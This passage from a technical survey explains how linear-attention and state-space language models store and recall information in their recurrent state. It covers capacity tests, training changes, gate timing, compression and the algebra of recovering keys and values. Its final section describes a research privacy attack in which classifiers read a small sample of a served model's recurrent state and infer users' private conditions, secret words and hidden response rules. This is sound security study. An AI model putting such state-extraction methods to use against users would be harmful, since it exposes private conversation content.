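The same study measured capacity with MQAR, the synthetic test with lists of key-value pairs. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, small models with states of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 entries recalled about one pair for every 32 state entries. At a fixed state size, the number of parameters (0.27 or 4.4 million) and the number of heads sharing the state (one or sixteen) made little difference in most configurations. Accuracy declined smoothly as the lists got longer, as one would expect from interference.

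One pair per 32 entries is 0.375 bits per entry, because half of the 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary served as values and picking one of 4,096 values takes 12 bits. With a vocabulary of 32,768, the models recalled one pair per 36 entries. If half of those tokens were again values, each took 14 bits, which gives 0.39 bits per entry. These similar results suggest that the limit is on the amount of information rather than the number of pairs.

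Each entry takes up 16 or 32 bits, so recall of this kind uses only a small fraction of the raw storage. But that doesn't explain the whole shortfall. At 0.375 bits per entry, the 12.6 million entries of the 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet described earlier would still hold about 4.7 million bits, enough for some 300,000 tokens at 15 bits each if the layers stored different things.

Lindqvist and Orvieto then tested the rule at the size of a real layer, where it predicts recall of about 3,600 pairs from 131,072 entries. They trained single layers on gradually longer lists, up to 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 pairs and plain linear attention 3,018. Eight heads with 128 key channels each could return at most 1,024 freely chosen values exactly, even with the pairs divided among the heads, so the layers must have recognised most of the values from noisy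 reads. They were also trained only on this task, while a layer in a language model has to keep track of much else about the text. These results indicate how much such a layer can learn to recall, but a language model may have good reasons to store less.

### Copying, before and after practice

Copying tests the same capacity without separate keys. A single layer reads 4,096 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, then reproduces them with its state frozen and the correct preceding tokens supplied at every step (teacher forcing). Plain linear attention got 91 percent of the tokens right, DeltaNet 90, Gated DeltaNet 88 and Kimi Delta Attention 48.5.

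All of these layers had the same state size, so the differences come from how they learned to use it. In the Kimi Delta Attention layer, 44 percent of the key channels had learned to forget so fast that their half-life was under one token, which left about 72 of the 128 channels in each head for lasting storage. Turning off the forgetting after training reduced accuracy to 0.4 percent, because the rest of the layer had adapted to it. These figures come from one training run per design. The layer that copied worst belongs to the design that best predicted ordinary text among the four recurrent language models.

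Lindqvist and Orvieto next took the DeltaNet and softmax language models and showed each of them a natural passage twice in a row. Under teacher forcing, a model can guess about half the tokens of the second copy from the wording alone, so only accuracy above that level is evidence of memory. With passages of 2,048 tokens, the softmax model predicted 95.4 percent of the copy correctly and DeltaNet 56 percent. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet was close to the 50 percent it reached without the first copy. (The softmax model fell to 33 percent there, because the two copies together were longer than any text in its training.)

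Fine-tuning the same DeltaNet model on copying raised its accuracy at 4,096 tokens to 99.8 percent without changing the size of its state. After more training on longer passages, it reached 98 percent at 16,384 tokens, so the state had already been large enough. But the model lost much of its ability to predict text it had not seen before, and its accuracy without an earlier copy of the text fell from 49.4 to 22.4 percent.

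Part of the reason may be that ordinary training includes too little practice at recall, since only 1.7 percent of tokens require it. But the softmax model learned to copy after training on the same text, so recall must also be harder for recurrent layers to learn. Lindqvist and Orvieto point to two biases proposed in earlier research: recurrent layers favour recent text, and they spread their reads over many tokens instead of selecting one. The copying experiments are consistent with both biases but do not distinguish between them.

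### Changing the training

If lack of practice is part of the problem, more practice should improve recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto tried two changes during the last fifth of training, keeping the architecture and the number of training tokens the same.

One change to training copied spans of about 64 tokens to later points in the same context, until repeated text made up about a tenth of the data. The other gave more weight to predictions that depend on distant text. For each token, it compared the model's prediction from the full context with its prediction from a window of at most 512 tokens. If the full context raised the log-probability of the correct token by more than one nat, that token could count up to five times as much in training. This reweighting can only strengthen recall that the model has already begun to learn, because a distant cue that the model doesn't use doesn't change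 its prediction, so the token gets no extra weight.

Across the four recurrent models, the two changes together raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 percentage points on extracting facts from documents and 5.2 points on answering questions about a supplied text. But they also worsened average perplexity, raising it by 2.0. Applying both changes throughout training worked better still for Kimi Delta Attention. Its extraction accuracy rose from 21.0 to 48.9 percent, close to the ordinary softmax model's 52.1 percent, while its perplexity increased by 1.8.

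On distant repeated pairs, the training changes brought all four recurrent models slightly ahead of the softmax model with standard training. But the softmax model also benefits from these changes, so it is fairer to compare the models when both kinds have them. Softmax then leads by 0.22 to 0.34 nats, compared with 0.33 to 0.56 when both have standard training. The changes removed about a third of the gap, so training accounts for a good part of the deficit, but most of it remains.

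### Deciding what to write

A recurrent model has to select what to keep as it reads, often before it reaches the question. In *Just read twice* (2024), Arora, Timalsina and colleagues gave recurrent models the prompt twice, so that the models had already read the question when the second pass began. If models recalled too little only because the question came late, putting it first should solve the problem.

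Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (*Beyond State Capacity*, 2026) tested recall in two pure Mamba-2 models, an NVIDIA model with 8 billion parameters and Mistral's Codestral-Mamba with 7.3 billion. The prompt names a person, lists a phonebook, and then asks for that person's ten-digit number. Because the name comes first, the model needs to store only one number, which takes about 33 bits. Each layer of the NVIDIA model has a state of more than a million entries, so capacity should not limit recall. Accuracy still fell steadily as the phonebook got longer.

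The researchers then put the word "target" in front of the right entry, which more than doubled the NVIDIA model's accuracy on long phonebooks. The word marks the entry as relevant as soon as it appears, so the model doesn't have to work this out from a name it read hundreds of tokens earlier. The amount the model must remember stays the same.

To see why this matters, it helps to write Mamba-2's update with its gate shown explicitly:

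S_t = e^(−aΔ_t) S_{t-1} + Δ_t v_t k_tᵀ

Here a is a positive constant for each head, and Δ_t is a number that the head computes from the current token. The larger Δ_t is, the more of the old state the head erases and the more strongly it writes the new token. To remember one phone number, a head needs large values of Δ_t on its digits and small values on the entries that follow, so that those entries barely change the state.

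Yarden and colleagues ran each prompt with and without the flag, then transplanted the gate values for the ten target digits from the flagged run into the unflagged one, in every layer. Accuracy rose nearly to the flagged level. The reverse transplant lowered the flagged run's accuracy to the unflagged level. Scaling up the gates on the target digits by a constant factor could bring accuracy close to 100 percent, and shrinking them could bring it close to zero. These interventions are strong evidence that the failure was mainly in writing the number to the state, since the models could retrieve it when the layers had written it strongly enough.

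The gates seem to go wrong because information about relevance becomes available too late. The researchers trained linear probes to tell the target entry from the others using each token's representation at successive layers. With the flag, the probes succeeded after one or two layers, but without it they reached their best performance only after nearly ten, and the gates reflected the difference several layers later still. The gate transplants, however, helped most in the early and middle layers, so some of the layers that matter most for retrieval have already written to the state before the gates separate the target from the distractors.

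Yarden and colleagues did not test delta-rule models. Gated DeltaNet uses separate numbers for forgetting and writing, so it could in principle store a token strongly without erasing what came before. But it also computes both numbers from the token's representation at the current layer, so it could have the same delay. The result does not conflict with the training experiments. Yarden and colleagues suggest that standard training may reward local prediction more than combining information from across a long context.

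According to Yarden and colleagues' summary, *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) compared transformers with state space models and traced retrieval to a few specialised heads. Some of these heads perform a "gather" step and others an "aggregate" step, which the state space models carry out less sharply. If this is right, the total state size of all heads overstates the memory available for recall, because most heads contribute little to it. A model could also have the right content in its state but fail to recall it because it reads the state too imprecisely.

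### How much of the state is in use

Researchers have also examined the state matrix S directly to see how much of it is used. Any matrix can be broken down into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called a singular value. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, the matrix is close to one that uses only those few directions. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *The Key to State Reduction in Linear Attention*, measure this with the effective rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. It ranges from close to 1, when one direction dominates, to the full dimension, when all directions are equally strong. In a DeltaNet model with 370 million parameters, they found that a few directions dominate the states.

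Weak directions can still hold information, as the two-pair memory worked through earlier shows. After the additive writes, the singular values of S are about 4.50 and 0.89, and its effective rank is 1.04 out of a possible 2. By this measure, the memory appears to hold only one item, but an analyst who knows the two keys can recover both values exactly. Effective rank measures how the strength of the state is distributed, not how much information it contains.

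A lopsided state makes reading fragile, because a query error along the strong direction can easily drown out content stored along the weak one. In this example, an error along the strong direction changes the output five times as much as an equal error along the weak one. Nazari and Rusch prove bounds that similarly link effective rank to retrieval error, and they argue that low rank can amplify noise in the query.

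Removing parts of the state tests more directly whether the model needs them. When Nazari and Rusch removed half the key channels from a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.8 to 17.3, even before any further training. They conclude that the model uses at most half of its capacity to predict the next token. But as with the rare pairs, most of the loss in recall doesn't show up in average prediction quality. Even after fine-tuning, the best average accuracy on retrieval tasks was 34.3 percent, down from 40.3 percent before the removal. With only 30 percent of the channels removed, the best was 38.0 percent.

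Wan and colleagues compressed another 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet without retraining. They kept the directions along which each head's keys varied most, instead of dropping channels, and kept more directions for heads whose states required them. The table gives results on their four-choice retrieval test, where random guessing would score 25 percent.

| State | Size per sequence | Retrieval accuracy |
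|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 MiB | 70.5% |
| Compressed, more directions for some heads | 12 MiB | 60.4% |
| Compressed, equal number for every head | 12 MiB | 46.1% |
| Compressed by removing key channels | 12 MiB | 33.2% |

The last row shows Nazari and Rusch's channel-removal method without the fine-tuning. At the same size it kept little of the model's recall, so the stored content evidently lies along directions that combine many channels rather than in a few channels. The advantage of unequal allocation suggests that some heads matter much more for retrieval than others. Even in the best version, compression to 12 MiB reduced accuracy by ten points and raised the loss on ordinary text from 2.290 to 2.534 nats.

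Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPQuant*, reduced the precision of each state entry in Qwen3.8-27B, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet and attention layers. On seven benchmarks that require long generated answers, including mathematics and programming, the model averaged 80.60 percent with 32-bit states and 80.59 percent with their method at about 6 bits per entry. Precision beyond about 6 bits per entry therefore seems to make no difference to these tasks.

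Simple rounding to 8 bits, by contrast, lowered the average to 71.86 percent, and rounding to 4 bits lowered it to 12.73 percent. On the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, the 4-bit version's score fell from 87.71 percent to zero. Errors accumulate because the model rounds the state again at every token, and a head that forgets slowly keeps old errors along with old content. Across the model's 2,304 recurrent heads, those with longer memories tended to accumulate larger errors. Yao and colleagues therefore give these heads more bits, and they scale the rows and columns of each state separately.

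The collapse under crude rounding also shows that the attention layers can't make up for a badly damaged recurrent state. It isn't evidence that the state stores reasoning steps, because large errors could ruin the answers by damaging information about grammar, topic or position in the text, or by corrupting the queries that the attention layers use to search their cache.

### Wrong answers from a state that holds the right one

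A model can answer wrongly because a layer never wrote the content to S strongly enough, as in the phonebook test, because forgetting or overwriting later removed it, or because the model failed to read content that was still there. An analyst could still find the answer in S only in the last case.

Lindqvist and Orvieto found the best evidence for failures of reading by changing the prompt but not the document. In the ordinary version, the prompt restates a question as an unfinished sentence, such as "The singer who played the Goblin King Jareth in the film 'Labyrinth' was". In the other version, the prompt is the four words just before the answer in the document, here "Goblin King (played by". Both prompts come after the document, so a recurrent model has the same state when it reaches either one.

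TriviaQA is a collection of trivia questions with supporting documents. The Kimi Delta Attention model answered 42.7 percent of the questions correctly with the ordinary prompt and 69.8 percent with the four-word cue. With the cue but no document, it answered only 7.1 percent correctly, so it was not simply guessing from the cue. For many documents, then, the state held the answer, but the model did not retrieve it with the ordinary prompt.

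The researchers also replaced each answer throughout the document with random words that the model couldn't have learned as the answer in training, so that "David Bowie" became "Syrup Check". The model produced the substitute 14.4 percent of the time with the ordinary prompt and 60.3 percent with the four-word cue. Some of this difference may be because "Syrup Check" is an implausible answer to a question about a singer, so the model could have retrieved it and still not given it as the answer. The softmax model showed a similar increase, from 16.4 to 73.8 percent, so such failures are not limited to recurrent states.

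Small changes of wording can matter even more. One test hides a number in 4,000 tokens of natural text. A Gated DeltaNet trained with both the repeated sentences and the reweighted loss gave the number in 4 percent of cases when the prompt ended with a colon, and in 88 percent when the prompt repeated the exact words that came before the number in the text. On the same task with the standard prompt, the Kimi Delta Attention model trained with both changes throughout scored 99 percent at 2,000 tokens, 40 percent at 4,000 and 97 percent at 8,000, which is hard to explain by gradual forgetting. At 4,000 tokens, it predicted 95 percent of the answer's tokens correctly when the experimenters supplied the correct earlier digits at each step.

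A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that S lacks the content, so S is worth examining even when the model fails. Examining S may still not reveal the content. In a version of the phonebook test with professions in place of numbers, Yarden and colleagues found that linear probes recovered the target profession from the state less well without the flag, where the model was also less accurate. A reasoning link that the text never states may also be missing from S because the model never derived it.

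## Can keys and values be worked out from the state matrix alone?

Keys and values can be worked out from the state matrix alone only if it holds a single pair. A recurrent state S is a sum of outer products, and many different sets of keys and values add up to the same matrix. If the text is short, an investigator can calculate the values from S and the keys. The latest write can be calculated from S and the previous state, and every write can be calculated from the full text and the model's weights. The investigator still has to find out what the resulting vectors mean.

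### With nothing but the state

The additive state from the two-pair example, with rows (3.6, 0.8) and (2.2, 1.6), came from writing (3, 1) at (1, 0) and (1, 2) at (0.6, 0.8). Writing (3.6, 2.2) at (1, 0) and (0.8, 1.6) at (0, 1) gives the same matrix, because each write fills in one column of S. The two histories differ in the second key and in both values. The layer's output for any query q is also the same for both histories, since it uses S only through the product S q.

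The ambiguity is much wider than these two histories. If the columns of a matrix K are the n keys and the columns of V are the n values, then S = V Kᵀ. For any invertible n × n matrix M,

S = V Kᵀ = (V M)(M⁻¹ Kᵀ)

so the columns of V M are another set of values that fits, with the rows of M⁻¹ Kᵀ as their keys. Gated DeltaNet scales its keys to length one, which narrows the choice, but not by much. If S has 128 key channels and full rank, an investigator can pick any 128 linearly independent unit vectors as keys and find values that reproduce S exactly. The number of pairs is open too, because S could equally be the sum of 200 writes or 2,000.

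Nazari and Rusch prove that the rank of S (the number of linearly independent rows) can't exceed the number of tokens, so a state of rank 5 needs at least five writes. After a single write, every row of S is a multiple of the key, so if the key has unit length, S determines both the key and the value up to sign. A few paragraphs of text will usually give S full rank, and the investigator can then learn very little from the rank.

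The singular value decomposition also splits S into outer products, but it may not recover the model's keys and values. It normally gives only one answer because it requires the directions to be perpendicular on both the key side and the value side, and the model's own keys and values need not be. In the example, the key-side directions are (0.94, 0.35) and (−0.35, 0.94). The first lies between the two real keys, and the second is 57 degrees away from the nearer one. Reads along them return (3.65, 2.62) and (−0.52, 0.72), neither of which was a value written to the state.

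The decomposition also fails to recover the alternative history, because its values overlap even though its keys are perpendicular. Singular vectors match the stored pairs only if the keys are mutually perpendicular, the values are too, and the writes differ in strength. Real keys may come fairly close to being perpendicular, since random unit keys in 128 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.09. But when many writes have similar strengths, even small overlaps can make the singular vectors thorough mixtures of the stored directions.

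*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that, in a toy model, the singular vectors of an attention head's weights come to line up with features because both change during training until they match. No comparable process shapes a recurrent state, because the layer builds S afresh from each text.

### With the state and the keys

An investigator who knows the keys can solve S = V Kᵀ for the values. If the keys are linearly independent, the least-squares solution is unique:

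V = S K (KᵀK)⁻¹

The product S K contains the reads at the known keys, including interference. KᵀK contains the overlap between each pair of keys, and multiplying S K by the inverse of KᵀK removes the interference.

In the example, the reads are (3.6, 2.2) at k1 and (2.8, 2.6) at k2, and the keys have a dot product of 0.6. The inverse of KᵀK has 1.5625 on the diagonal and −0.9375 off the diagonal. The first value is therefore 1.5625 × (3.6, 2.2) − 0.9375 × (2.8, 2.6) = (3, 1). Swapping the two weights gives the second value, (1, 2).

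Sieberling and colleagues relate this kind of memory to an older scheme for storing symbolic structures, which binds each filler (here the value) to a role (here the key) and adds the bindings together. Retrieving a filler requires a vector that matches its role, so in this scheme, too, the reader must already have the keys.

The calculation has no unique solution when there are more keys than key channels. Suppose the investigator thinks the layer may also have written a value at a third key, (0, 1), which equals 1.25 k2 − 0.75 k1. The true values for the three keys are (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0), but (6, 1), (−4, 2) and (4, 0) give the same S. Standard software would pick the solution with the smallest total squared length, which is (2.76, 1.42), (1.40, 1.30) and (−0.32, 0.56). All three of these values are wrong, even though together they fit S perfectly.

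The limit of d_k exact pairs per head therefore applies to the investigator as well as to the model. If every token writes a pair, a head with 128 key channels reaches that limit after 128 tokens, or about a paragraph. Similar keys make recovery less accurate well before then. If the entries of S contain small independent errors, two keys that overlap by 0.6 increase the error in each recovered number by a factor of 1.25, and two that overlap by 0.99 increase it by a factor of 7.

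Reading values from the state requires keys, which the weights of a one-layer model can supply without the text. Each vocabulary token always produces the same query in such a model, so an investigator can try them all. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) did this with a simplified Mamba trained on MQAR, the synthetic recall test. They removed its gates and nonlinearities, which leaves additive linear attention with a short convolution. They read the state with the query for every token and scored each result against the output vector of every token. The state itself looked random, but the resulting table of possible keys against possible values approximately showed the pairs in the text.

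This method recognises tokens instead of solving for exact vectors, so it isn't bound by the d_k limit. Koren and colleagues estimate the probability that the right token gets the highest score as

Φ(√(d_k d_v / (n + d_k)) − √(2 log N))

where n is the number of pairs, N is the vocabulary size and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 128 key channels, 128 value channels and 1,024 tokens, the formula gives 99 percent accuracy with about 320 pairs. The formula closely matches their simplified models, and a full one-layer Mamba follows the same curve after they adjust one constant. In a deep language model, though, the key for "tower" depends on what the lower layers have made of the preceding text, so there is no finite list of candidates to try.

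### With two successive states

The difference between two successive states isolates the latest write. Rearranging the Gated DeltaNet update gives

S_t − α_t S_{t-1} = u_t k_tᵀ,  u_t = β_t (v_t − α_t S_{t-1} k_t)

The right-hand side has rank one, so every row of the difference is a multiple of k_t. Scaling any nonzero row to length one gives the key, and multiplying the difference by the key gives the correction u_t. Only the sign remains undetermined, because negating both vectors leaves their product unchanged.

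In the version of the example with α = 0.5 and β = 1, the first state has the rows (3, 0) and (1, 0), and the second has the rows (1.56, 0.08) and (1.52, 1.36). Subtracting half the first state from the second leaves (0.06, 0.08) and (1.02, 1.36). Both rows point along (0.6, 0.8), which is k2, and their lengths give u = (0.1, 1.7). This differs from the value (1, 2) because the decayed memory already returned (0.9, 0.3) at k2, and the layer wrote only the difference. Adding (0.9, 0.3) to u recovers the value.

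Recovering the value requires the write strength β_t, which the states alone don't determine. For a general β_t, the value is u_t/β_t + α_t S_{t-1} k_t. The states do determine S_t k_t, which is what the memory returns for the key k_t right after the write.

The investigator may not need to know the gate. If S_{t-1} has rank three or more, the true α_t is the only value of α for which S_t − αS_{t-1} has rank one or less, since any other value leaves part of the old state behind. In practice, recovery depends on numerical precision, because a small write can be lost in the rounding error of a large state. A token's key also cannot be recovered if the memory already predicted its value, because the update then only applies the decay.

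The same method works for Kimi Delta Attention if the investigator has all the per-channel gates. RWKV-7 is harder because it erases at one key and writes at another, so the difference generally has rank two. Splitting a rank-two matrix into its original outer products is ambiguous in the same way as splitting S itself.

Speculative decoding shows why a single state isn't enough. A small model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them together and may reject the last few. If it does, its state must go back to what it was after the last accepted token. Liou and colleagues point out that the update has no easily computed inverse and that S contains no token history, so the serving program vLLM saves a copy of the state for every proposed token. Those copies are the successive states that an investigator would need. Liou and colleagues' own method, ReplaySSM, saves the state only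 occasionally and logs the writes in between, so the writes don't have to be deduced.

If the two states are several tokens apart, their difference, after accounting for the gates, combines all the writes in between. An investigator who also has the keys can still solve for each correction if those keys are linearly independent. The text can therefore be far longer than d_k tokens, as long as someone saved the state often enough.

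### With the full text and the weights

Anyone with the text and the weights can run the model and record every key, value, gate and write strength. How much of each write survives in the final state matrix S depends on what "the stored value" means.

In an additive memory, a single gate shrinks each old pair without changing its key or the direction of its value. Per-channel gates also change the key's direction. For example, gates of 1 and 0.5 turn the key (0.6, 0.8) into (0.6, 0.4), which points 19 degrees away from the original, so a query that matches the old key no longer matches the stored one as well. *Muir* (2026) adds that a per-channel gate can't erase one pair without weakening everything else stored along the same channel.

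Under the delta rule, two descriptions of the same state are equally correct. The ungated example, with α = β = 1, ends with the rows (2.52, −0.64) and (1.84, 1.12). This matrix is the sum of (3, 1) stored at k1 and the correction (−0.8, 1.4) stored at k2. It is also the sum of the two original values, with (1, 2) stored at k2 and (3, 1) stored at (0.64, −0.48), which is what remains of k1 after the second write removed its overlap with k2. "The stored value" can therefore mean at least three things.

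| Meaning | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| The value the layer computed (v) | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| The correction it wrote (u) | (3, 1) | (−0.8, 1.4) |
| What the final state returns at the original key | (2.52, 1.84) | (1, 2) |

The least-squares formula recovers the corrections in the middle row. An investigator who mistook them for values would report (−0.8, 1.4) for the second pair, although a query with that pair's key returns (1, 2). S still contains the value the layer computed for the first pair, but a query with that pair's key no longer returns it. A unit query along the changed address, (0.8, −0.6), returns (2.4, 0.8), which is 80 percent of (3, 1) with no interference from the second pair.

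When keys overlap, S_{t-1} k_t may be leakage from other pairs, as it was in the ungated example, where the layer had not yet written anything at k2. Descriptions of the delta rule can obscure this, as when Wan and colleagues describe S_{t-1} k_t as the value previously stored for the current key.

For a memory with both a gate and the delta rule, the general form of the second description is

S_t = Σ_i β_i v_i k̃_iᵀ

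where k̃_i is the original key k_i after every later gate and erasure has acted on it. The length of k̃_i shows how much of the write is left. If a later token writes at the same key with β = 1, then k̃_i is zero, and nobody can recover v_i from S by any method, even though the log shows that the layer once wrote it. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, uses the same product of gates and erasures to follow a small change to a Gated DeltaNet state through later tokens.

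If researchers don't find an unstated reasoning link such as France in the final state, the log of writes can help them tell whether no layer wrote it or later tokens erased it. They can look for the link in the values the layers computed, without examining S.

### Reading from the value side

So far every read has started from a key and returned a value. Multiplying by the transpose of S goes in the other direction. For an additive memory and any vector e with d_v entries,

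Sᵀ e = Σ_i (v_iᵀ e) k_i

The result is a sum of keys, each weighted by how well its value matches e. This seems to offer a way to find the key under which the model stored a known value, such as a vector for France.

The two-pair example shows the difficulty. With the second value, (1, 2), as e, the read returns (8, 4), which points exactly halfway between k1 and k2. The second value's dot product with itself is 5, and its dot product with the first value is also 5 because the first value is longer, so the read gives both keys equal weight. With the first value as e, the read returns (13, 4), which is 17 degrees away from k1.

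Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual DeltaNet*, build a new layer around this operation. They say that it doesn't in general invert the map from keys to values, and so doesn't recover the original keys. They don't test this, but the algebra supports it. A clean read from the value side requires e to be perpendicular to every other stored value, and the standard delta rule corrects errors only in reads that start from keys. If several keys have the same value, as when a text mentions three monuments in France, the read returns the sum of their keys. An investigator who knows all the values can solve for the keys by least squares, but only if the values are linearly independent. Solving for values has the same kind of limit.

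Dual DeltaNet doesn't need the original keys to find similar content in its memory. At each token, the layer picks out some features of the new value, reads a sum of the addresses that already hold similar content, and moves that content towards the current key to avoid storing it in many places. On synthetic retrieval tests, one-billion-parameter models averaged 74.5 percent with this layer and 64.3 percent with Kimi Delta Attention. On real documents, they scored 31.2 and 30.9 percent. These scores are evidence that the sum of addresses helps the model organise its memory, but they don't show whether an analyst could separate the sum into individual keys. The extra correction raises the rank of each write to two, so comparing successive states would no longer reveal the key directly.

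The idea came from *DART* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier model built on Mamba-2. DART keeps a separate state for each chunk of text and multiplies each state, on its value side, by a vector computed from the current token. It uses the results to decide which chunks to read from. The paper calls these results "keys", but they change with the current token, so they are not the keys the layer used to write the content.

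### From vectors to meaning

Suppose an investigator has recovered a value exactly. It is a list of perhaps 128 numbers without a label. In the one-layer model that Koren and colleagues studied, the weights lead almost directly from the state to the vocabulary, so scoring the vector against each token's output vector gives it a label. But even there the individual entries of S mean nothing by themselves. Koren and colleagues note that rotating one set of weights and undoing the rotation in the next gives a different model with identical behaviour. Nazari and Rusch prove the same for the keys and queries of DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. Rotating both together changes the numbers in S and leaves every output as it was. (The short convolutions in real layers work channel by channel, so they restrict such rotations, but two separately trained models still have no reason to settle on the same axes.)

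In a deep model, much more processing separates S from a word. *ReaDy* (2026) distinguishes the raw read S_t q_t from the layer's output, which comes after a normalisation step and another gate. The layer also combines the reads of all its heads, and the layers above process the result further. A common shortcut skips these steps and compares a vector directly with the output embedding, the table of vectors the model uses to score each possible next token. Young's formula for the effect of a write on a token's score uses this shortcut, and its results differ between models, layers and heads. The comparison also shows only which words a vector makes more likely. A vector that represents France as a step towards "Paris" may never make the word "France" more likely, and the comparison would then miss it.

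Each head computes its values with its own weights, so the vector for France in one head generally doesn't resemble the vector for France in another. Heads in later layers also write content that has gone through more processing. A large hybrid has thousands of recurrent heads, and linear algebra alone can't show what the vectors in any of them mean. Researchers have to work that out from texts where they already know what the model has read, either by training a decoder or by learning a set of typical writes.

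## What have trained decoders recovered from the states of real models?

Researchers have trained decoders that use a model's recurrent state to rebuild short passages, identify facts and instructions from a few options, and estimate the age of a text's author. They have also learned dictionaries of typical writes to the state, some of which can partly replace the model's own writes. Nearly everything recovered so far appeared in the input. The main exceptions are attributes such as age, which may have been inferred by the decoder rather than the model.

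### Rebuilding the text

One way to find out what a state contains is to train a network to turn it back into text. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) did this for the original Mamba, an older relative of the models discussed here. Each entry of Mamba's state decays at its own rate. They used an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses an input and a decoder network that tries to rebuild the input from the compressed version. The encoder was an ordinary Mamba language model with frozen weights, and the compressed version was its state after reading a passage. The decoder was a second copy of the model that started from this state instead of an empty one. Hossain and colleagues trained the decoder to write out the passage, with a separate decoder for each passage length.

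For the smallest model, with 130 million parameters, the overlap between the original words and the rebuilt ones was 98.6 percent at 4 tokens, 85.0 percent at 128 and 66.6 percent at 256. The score for very short passages is weak evidence about the recurrent state, because the decoder also received the contents of Mamba's short convolution, which stores the last few tokens directly. The convolution can't help much at 256 tokens. Larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, generally did better on long passages.

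Storage capacity is unlikely to be the limit. At 15 bits per token, 256 tokens take about 4,000 bits, and even the smallest model's state contains several hundred thousand numbers. Either the model didn't keep all the text or the decoder didn't learn to read it, and the experiment can't show which.

On news text of 256 tokens, reconstructions from the smallest model left out 50.8 percent of numbers, more than any other part of speech, compared with 22.7 percent of numbers for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. In one example, the decoder wrote "57" where the original had "42", so it recovered the presence of a number but not its value. A decoder that is itself a language model can fill gaps with plausible words, so a fluent reconstruction doesn't prove that the state held every word. Hossain and colleagues also report that tokens at the start of a passage went missing up to six times as often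 as those at the end, but the caption of the matching figure gives the opposite pattern, so the effect of position is unclear.

This decoder is meant to recover the exact wording of the input, so its successes are evidence only about stated content. The same limit applies to a result on names from Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*. They studied sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of them, so that the model has to supply the other. They found evidence that the recurrent part of a single layer, layer 39, stores the names in a linear form, which a linear probe could read.

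Models don't always lose numbers. RecurrentGemma, a Google model, combines attention limited to the last 2,048 tokens with recurrent layers whose state is a vector instead of a matrix. In an informal version of the phonebook test described earlier, with hundreds of entries and the name to look up given first, the 9-billion-parameter model gave the right number about 87 percent of the time, even though the entry was outside the attention window by the time it answered.

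This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the recurrent state carried the number. Each attention layer can pass information along by up to 2,048 tokens, so stacked layers can reach further than any one layer alone. A correct answer also doesn't show what form the number took in the state. *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval* reports that the smaller RecurrentGemma-2B failed completely to retrieve an item hidden in a long text when all its attention heads were switched off, but did nearly as well as the full model with only two of its ten heads left on. A hybrid model might therefore carry a number in its recurrent state and still need attention to copy it out.

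### Facts and instructions from a small sample of the state

A decoder that only has to choose among a few options needs much less of the state. A service may keep a conversation's recurrent state between requests, and *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what an attacker could learn from part of it. The hypothetical attacker knows the model and has already run it on the conversations of other people whose details are known. From the target's conversation, the attacker gets 8,192 entries of the state and no text.

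Fu and colleagues tested an attack on Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid with 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and six attention layers. The attack used 8,192 entries, or 0.17 percent of the state. In the main experiments, the attacker did not see the values of these entries. Instead, Fu and colleagues rounded each entry to eight bits, counted the ones among those bits, and trained linear classifiers on the counts.

Each synthetic conversation contained a private condition, an unrelated "vault word", and rules for how the model should respond to three commands called PING, STATUS and VERIFY. Every item had four possible values, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The classifiers were trained on conversations for 384 people and tested on differently worded conversations for 128 others. The table shows their accuracy in two separate runs.

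| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Private condition | 83.6% | 89.1% |
| Vault word | 43.0% | 33.6% |
| Condition and vault word together (guessing: 6.25%) | 36.7% | 29.7% |
| Rule for PING | 50.0% | 47.7% |
| Rule for STATUS | 43.0% | 43.8% |
| Rule for VERIFY | 35.2% | 40.6% |

All of these items appeared in the text, and the classifiers only had to choose each one from four options. They picked the right vault word less than half the time, and reading out an unknown word is a far harder task. The private condition was much easier to identify. On Granite-4.0-H-350M, a small hybrid with Mamba-2 layers, classifiers given a similar sample identified the condition in 68.8 and 82.8 percent of cases in two runs, and the response rule in every case. When entries were chosen during training for their usefulness, 32 were enough to identify the condition 75 percent of the time.

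In another set of Qwen conversations, the model acted on information that the classifier often failed to decode. The model obeyed its STATUS rule for 123 of 128 people, but the classifier identified the rule for only 47. The classifier received a tiny sample of the recurrent state, while the model could use the whole state and the attention cache.

Fu and colleagues also tested how long the information lasts. They trained classifiers on states from one point in the conversation and applied them unchanged after 24 more turns on public topics, when the whole history was just under 950 tokens long. The classifiers still identified the condition for 42.2 percent of people and a response rule for 45.3 percent. On control conversations with the same public turns but without the original private details, they matched the original condition 21.1 percent of the time and the original rule 25.8 percent.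 Accuracy may have dropped from its earlier level because later writes changed the form of the information without erasing it, in which case a classifier trained on the later states might have done better.

Copying recurrent states between conversations showed that the model uses some of what those states hold. Fu and colleagues took pairs of conversations with the same public content but different VERIFY rules, and copied the recurrent state from one into the other before the model read the next question, leaving the attention cache unchanged. The copied state shifted the difference between the model's scores for the two possible responses by an average of 1.81 logits towards the response that the source conversation's rule required, which multiplies the odds of that response by about six. The shift was in this direction in all 384 pairs, and it still averaged 1.59 logits after 24 public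 turns.

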